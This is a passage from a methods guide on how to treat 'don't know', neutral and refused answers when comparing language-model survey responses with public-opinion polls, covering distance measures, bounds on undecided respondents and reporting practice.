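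More recent models also hedge often when given the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing between two options. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of their replies, depending on the model. The questions compared values and didn't come from opinion polls, so the rates don't apply to surveys, but they show how much hedging a forced choice can hide.

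Research on rating scales points in both directions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tested models as synthetic survey respondents, found that every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did, and that most used it clearly more. Merzlyakova and colleagues instead found that three small models tended to avoid the middle. They used ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, in which a short story about a man and a woman doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. The models could pick "undetermined" from a list, rate their agreement with a statement about one of the two people, or reply freely. These are the shares of replies that Merzlyakova and colleagues counted as neutral:

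| Model | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 21.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0% | 39.4% | 66.3% |

Every model was least neutral on the rating scale. This may be partly because some versions of the scale had only two points, and so no midpoint. A low rating is also hard to interpret, because a model that strongly disagrees with "the boy is bad at math" may be favoring the boy or rejecting a claim that the story doesn't support. Since no people rated the same statements, this experiment can't show directly that models use the midpoint less than people do.

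*Probable but Not Valid* is the better guide to simulated survey respondents because it compares models with people. The BBQ results are more useful for showing that a model's rate of neutral answers depends on the answer format. A direct test would be to ask the same models the same opinion questions with and without a persona, and count the middle answers each time.

That count has to come from individual answers, because an average near the midpoint can hide strong disagreement. Gemma's average bias on the ambiguous rating questions was almost zero (−0.1%), yet 24.4% of its ratings expressed strong agreement with a stereotype. Ratings in the opposite direction cancelled them out. Averaging across statements can have a similar effect. If a simulated person gives a 4 out of 5 to both "I enjoy new ideas" and "I usually resist new ideas", reversing the second rating turns it into a 2, and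 the average is a neutral 3. This risk is realistic because *Probable but Not Valid* found that models agreed with reversed statements more than people did.

How often a model gives neutral answers is also a poor guide to which way it leans. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured social bias with and without an extra option, either "skip" or "prefer not to answer". It calls these options neutral, although they are ways of not answering. Models chose them, but adding them rarely changed the measured bias by more than five percentage points, and the models that chose them most often weren't reliably the least biased.

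### Midpoint, separate category or no ordered score

An analyst can put the neutral option at the midpoint, treat it as a category with no position, or drop it and renormalize the rest. For Models E and F, these choices give three different verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Treatment of "neither" | Model E | Model F | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, Wasserstein distance | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
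| Separate category, total variation | 0.50 | 0.40 | F |
| Separate category, Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.44 | 0.46 | E |
| Dropped, total variation | 0.071 | 0.271 | E |

The midpoint is the natural place for a neutral option that lies between the other answers, as "about the right amount" does. But scoring neutral answers there treats indifferent and uninformed people as moderates.

Treating the neutral option as a separate category avoids assumptions about what people meant by it, but the measure then also ignores the order of the other answers. This matters little on a question with only two sides but more on a longer scale. The two measures give different results for Models E and F because Jensen–Shannon penalizes Model F more heavily for never giving an answer that 30% of people gave.

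Dropping "neither" is the hardest choice to defend for an opinion score, because it discards a position that people took. Model E looks excellent under this treatment only because the comparison ignores 80% of its answers. Dropping neutral answers makes more sense for a narrower task. *Mind the Gap* does so because it ranks values against each other, and too many ties would make the rankings useless.

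An ordered measure doesn't suit questions whose answers have no clear order. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have one. One question asks what is best for a woman who wants to become a top executive: having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, or not having any. OpinionQA numbers these answers 1, 2 and 3, so waiting counts as the midpoint between having children early and having none. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the Wasserstein distance only for ordered questions and offers total variation for questions of any type. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein for ordered questions and the Jensen–Shannon distance for the rest. With either approach, the analyst should report separate averages for the two groups of questions, because a distance of 0.25 on one measure doesn't mean the same as 0.25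 on the other.

The choice of distance measure can change which real model is closer to the public. Merzlyakova and colleagues let models answer 158 gender questions freely, then sorted the replies into the survey's options. Mistral 7B was closer to the public than Llama 3.1 8B by Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272), but Llama was closer by Jensen–Shannon distance (0.475 against 0.508). Both differences were larger than the statistical uncertainty. The position of neutral answers may explain only part of the reversal, because the Jensen–Shannon distance included "Refused" and the Wasserstein distance left it out.

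## Choosing a treatment and reporting it

An analyst who computes scores under several treatments before choosing one may also be choosing which model scores best. It is safer to choose the treatment first, based on the purpose of the comparison. Forecasting a poll, studying people who hold an opinion and testing a chatbot each require a different treatment.

### Predicting a published poll

A model used in place of a poll also has to predict the share of people who answer "don't know", because readers will see that share in the results. On zoning, "don't know" (29%) was more common than support for limiting the rules (28%).

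The main objection to forecasting the "don't know" rate is that it depends on the questionnaire as well as the public. The forecast should therefore be for a particular form of the question, and the model should get the same options as people. If people weren't offered "don't know", a forecast of zero is about right but isn't evidence of skill.

An analyst could also estimate the "don't know" rate from past polls and use the model only for the split between the two sides. If the estimate for zoning were 29%, the correct rate, the model's 59–41 split would become 42% "limit", 29% "keep" and 29% "don't know". The total variation distance would fall from 0.31 to 0.14, but the distance among people who took a side would still be 0.196. Analysts who publish such a forecast should state which part came from the model.

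Some published results leave out undecided people by convention. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) uses a New York Times/Siena College poll from mid-2024 in which 49% of registered voters chose Donald Trump, 41% chose Joe Biden, and 10% volunteered "don't know" or refused. Researchers who study election polls usually convert such results to a two-party share, here 0.49 / 0.90 = 54.4% for Trump. A model that forecasts the two-party share doesn't need to predict how many people are undecided.

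### Comparing people who hold a view

Dropping nonanswers makes sense for studying how people with opinions divide. In the experiments that added or removed a "don't know" option, both versions of the question gave nearly the same overall balance between the two sides once the researchers dropped these answers. Dropping them also prevents a difference between questionnaires from looking like a difference in opinion.

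The drawback is that the people who remain differ from one question to the next. For example, if the analyst drops everyone in Pew Research Center's 2023 survey who had never heard of Narendra Modi, 72% of Americans aged 65 and over remain, but only about 42% of those under 30. Calling the result "Americans' opinion of Modi" would hide this age gap.

The claim should include the group it applies to, for example "among the 71% of adults who chose a side on zoning". Chapala and colleagues do this well in a single paragraph that describes the group, the weighting and the nonresponse they removed.

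### Judging an assistant that people use

People who use a chatbot see its refusals, so an evaluation of the chatbot should include them. This requires letting the model reply freely.

The public's rate of nonanswers is a poor target for an assistant. Santurkar and colleagues note that exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable, and they offer OpinionQA as a probe of model behavior rather than a benchmark to optimize. Their caution applies even more to matching the public's ignorance. An assistant that claimed never to have heard of Modi in 40% of its conversations would match the American public but fail people who asked about India.

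Whether an assistant should refuse opinion questions is more debatable. A refusal may frustrate a user who wants a direct answer, but a company may have good reasons to keep its product from taking sides on abortion. A distance that includes refusals counts any departure from the human refusal rate as an error, without justifying that choice. It is better to publish the refusal rate for each question and let readers judge the refusals.

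The distance among the remaining answers is still worth reporting because it describes the opinions users actually encounter. If the model seldom takes a position, the report should include the small number of answers used to calculate that distance.

### Reporting two numbers

For most comparisons, the analyst can report the gap in nonanswer rates, here the model's rate minus the people's, alongside the distance between the model's and the people's substantive answers, measured here by total variation. Models C and D are the invented zoning models that swapped ranks when the treatment changed.

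| | People's nonanswers | Model's nonanswers | Gap | Distance among substantive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump approval, GPT-4o-mini | 3% | About 0% | −3 points | 0.039 |
| Zoning, published result | 29% | 0% | −29 points | 0.196 |
| Zoning, Model C | 29% | 30% | +1 point | 0.109 |
| Zoning, Model D | 29% | 0% | −29 points | 0.004 |

The published zoning result and Model D have the same gap in rates, but the published result had the wrong side in the lead, while Model D matched the split almost perfectly. A single distance with "don't know" kept would be 0.31 for the published result and 0.29 for Model D, so they would look about equally bad.

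When averaging over many questions, the analyst should ignore the sign of each gap. Otherwise a model whose nonanswer rate is 20 points too high on one question and 20 points too low on another will have an average gap of zero.

The two numbers can't always rank models. If one model is better on both, it wins, but Model C has the better rate and Model D has the better split. To choose between them, the analyst has to decide how much a gap in rates matters compared with a difference in opinion. Let w be that weight:

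combined score = distance among substantive answers + w × size of the gap

Model C scores 0.109 + 0.01w and Model D scores 0.004 + 0.29w. Model D is closer to the public when the weight w is below about 0.37, and Model C is closer when w is above that. At that weight, a 10-point gap in nonanswer rates counts as much as 3.7 points of misplaced opinion.

The right weight, w, depends on what the user needs, so no survey can determine it. Dropping nonanswers and reporting one distance is also a choice of weight, because it sets w to zero. An analyst who wants a ranking should state the weight used and, if possible, the weight at which the ranking would change.

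Both numbers also need a simple baseline. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of how well models replicate a human survey, models seemed to match people's numerical answers well on the mean but did worse than a simple baseline on the whole distribution. The study therefore recommends comparing distributions with an explicit baseline. On zoning, an even split between the two sides does better than the model.

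### What the poll establishes without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has worked since the 1980s on what data can establish without assumptions about the people who gave no answer. In a two-candidate race, Dominitz and Manski calculate the lowest and highest support that is consistent with a poll if nothing is known about people who didn't answer. Let s be a side's share among people who answered and a be the nonanswer rate:

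lowest possible share = (1 − a) s

highest possible share = (1 − a) s + a

The lowest value assumes that every missing person opposes that side, and the highest assumes that every missing person supports it. For limiting zoning rules:

- lowest: 0.71 × 0.394 = 28%
- highest: 28% + 29% = 57%

Support for keeping the rules could likewise be anywhere from 43% to 72%. If every respondent who answered "don't know" had an unstated opinion, we couldn't tell from the poll which side was ahead.

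The model's 59% is outside the range. Even if all of the undecided people secretly wanted to limit the rules, support would be two points lower than the model's figure. That is a small margin for a poll of 1,500 people, though. The highest possible share is 100% minus the 43% who chose "keep", and the usual 95% margin of sampling error on that 43% is:

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,500) = 2.5 points

The true upper limit could therefore be about 60%, or a little higher once the margin of error accounts for weighting. The model's figure would be possible only if nearly every undecided person were on the same side and the sample were also somewhat off by chance.

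A figure inside the range is much weaker evidence in a model's favor. Models that predicted 30% and 55% would both pass, although at least one of them must be badly wrong. The test is stricter when few people answer "don't know". On Trump approval, only 3% did, so the range is 42% to 45%.

These ranges account only for people who took part but didn't answer. Dominitz and Manski also count everyone a pollster tried to reach without success. The New York Times/Siena poll had a response rate of about 1.4%, and with no assumptions about the other 98.6%, their estimate for Trump is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Almost any model's result would fall within that range. Using the method for "don't know" answers alone assumes that the participants represent the public, as nearly every comparison with a poll already does.

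The ranges also assume that every undecided person has an opinion. If none of them does, the share of adults who want to limit the rules is 28%.

### Dividing the undecided between the sides

An analyst who needs one figure has to allocate the "don't know" answers somehow. *Proportional allocation* divides them in the same ratio as everyone else's answers, which gives the same result as dropping them and renormalizing. *Equal allocation* gives half to each side:

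| Assumption about undecided people | Support for limiting the rules | Difference from the model's 59% |
|---|---|---|
| All want to keep the rules | 28% | 31 points |
| They split like everyone else | 39.4% | 19.6 points |
| They split evenly | 28% + 14.5% = 42.5% | 16.5 points |
| All want to limit the rules | 57% | 2 points |

Equal allocation gives the same 0.165 as the Wasserstein distance with "don't know" at the midpoint. Both methods treat an undecided person as half a supporter and half an opponent.

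The two allocations differ by a × |s − ½|, so the choice matters most when many people are undecided and the rest lean heavily to one side. The difference is 0.29 × 0.106, or about 3 points, on zoning, and less than half a point in the New York Times/Siena poll, where 10% of voters were undecided. If 29% of the public were undecided and 90% of the people with a view supported a policy, the difference would be nearly 12 points.

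Dominitz and Manski favor the equal split when nothing is known about the missing people, because it limits the worst possible error. The equal split gives the middle of the range of possible values, so on zoning it can be off by at most 14.5 points, while the proportional figure could be off by 57 − 39.4 = 17.6 points. Their argument doesn't assume that undecided people split evenly.

They also combine this worst case with sampling error, in what they call the total margin of error. With n people taking a side, it is:

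½ √[(1 − a)² / n + a²]

About 1,065 people took a side on zoning, which gives a margin of 14.5 points. With ten times as many people, it would still round to 14.5 points, because a larger sample doesn't reveal what undecided people think.

Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment mostly supports the proportional split, because removing the "don't know" option barely moved overall opinion towards 50–50. Opinion moved more among poorly informed people on subjects such as the estate tax, so the proportional split is less safe on obscure subjects.

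In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticize the habit of assuming that answers are missing at random. They cite Manski's law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Many researchers assume that answers are missing at random because it is customary, without checking whether this is plausible for their data.

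A compromise is to assume that undecided people differ from the rest by no more than some amount, d. Support then lies between s − d × a and s + d × a. The less informed group's answers on the estate tax give a rough idea of a suitable d. For the 56% who would have given no answer to shift that group's support by 10 points, they must have differed from the others by about 10 / 0.56 = 18 points. Using that limit for zoning:

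0.394 ± 0.18 × 0.29 = 34% to 45%

This range is much narrower than 28% to 57%, and the model's 59% is far outside it. But the 18 points come from another issue and from answers people gave when they had no "don't know" option, so an analyst should try other limits too.

The limit can also apply in only one direction. Dominitz and Manski consider a case where supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer polls, so the missing voters are up to 10 points less favorable to the leader. The same approach would suit questions where people may hide an unpopular view, like the school integration question Berinsky studied.

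### A yardstick from two halves of one survey

A distance of 0.196 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart two groups of people can be for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Split-sample experiments can provide such a distance. The analyst measures the distance between two random halves of one survey that differ only in whether people could choose "don't know", and compares the model's distance with it.

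The American question about confidence in Modi is one example. The figures for the half that could answer "never heard of this person" come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023), and those for the other half come from Pew Research Center's account of the experiment:

| | Option shown | Option not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Some confidence | 20% | 34% |
| Not too much confidence | 25% | 42% |
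| A lot, or none at all | 13% | 24%, together with "no answer" |
| Never heard of this person | 40% | Not offered |
| No answer | 2% | Included in the 24% above |

If "never heard of" counts as a separate answer, the total variation distance is at least 0.40, because 40% of one half gave an answer that nobody in the other half could give.

To find the distance with nonanswers dropped, the analyst needs to know how many people in the second half left the question blank. The likely range is about 3% to 11%. Blanks were more common without the option, so the share was probably above 2%, and 11% is what remains of the 24% if strong answers were as common as in the first half. The first half's shares among people with a view are 20/58 = 34.5%, 25/58 = 43.1% and 13/58 = 22.4%. For the second half:

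- with 3% blank, the shares are 35.1%, 43.3% and 21.6%, and the distance is about 0.01
- with 11% blank, they are 38.2%, 47.2% and 14.6%, and the distance is about 0.08

Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.02 between samples of this size, so the lower figure amounts to no difference at all.

The experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien gives similar results for policy questions. When a question has two sides, the total variation distance among people who answered equals the shift in support. This shift was at most 0.03 for the whole sample but reached 0.10 for poorly informed people on the estate tax. When nonanswers are included, the distance on each question is at least the difference in nonanswer rates, which ranged from about 0.06 to nearly 0.39.

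| | "Don't know" kept | "Don't know" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves, confidence in Modi | At least 0.40 | About 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Two halves, eight policies | At least about 0.06 to 0.39 | At most 0.03 |
| Model and public, zoning | 0.31 | 0.196 |

With "don't know" kept, the distance between the model and the public is no larger than the distance a single answer option can create between two halves of the public. Dropping "don't know" makes it more than twice the largest distance found between the two halves of a whole sample. The form of the question could easily produce a distance like the one with "don't know" kept, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to produce the one with "don't know" dropped.

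The yardstick shows whether a distance is large, but it doesn't justify the model's failure to answer "don't know", because the model was offered that option and the people who never chose it were not. The best yardstick would come from the same question, which here would mean asking it of half the zoning sample without the "don't know/not sure" option.

The two halves should differ only in whether the option is offered. In Pew Research Center's 2019 phone survey, 38% had some confidence in Modi and 15% had not too much. With nonanswers dropped, the distance between that survey and the 2023 half with the option is about 0.25. But the surveys were four years apart, and one was by phone and the other online, so this figure mixes changes in opinion with differences in method.

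### What to report

Readers can check a treatment only if the study reports what it removed. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), which tested whether models could fill in missing survey answers, reports that it started with 646 people in a survey about light electric vehicles and kept 426. It removed the other 34% for missing or "don't know" answers. Separate counts for each question would show whether one difficult question caused most of the loss.

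The following list covers the choices that most affect a comparison. The right-hand column gives the entries for the zoning question, using Morris's published results.

| What to report | Zoning question |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and the people the claim covers | Predicting a poll of American adults |
| Nonanswer options shown to people and to the model | "Don't know/not sure" for both |
| How the model answered, and how the analyst coded refusals and invalid output | One listed option, word for word; counts of refusals and invalid output not published |
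| Nonanswer rates for each question | People 29%, model 0% |
| Nonanswer rates for each group | Not published |
| Questions, people and answers removed | None removed from the published shares |
| Scores under at least two treatments | Total variation 0.31 with "don't know" kept, 0.196 with it dropped |
| Range of possible opinion if every nonanswer hid a view | 28% to 57% for limiting the rules; model 59% |
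| Whether rankings change with the treatment | No: an even guess is closer than the model under both |
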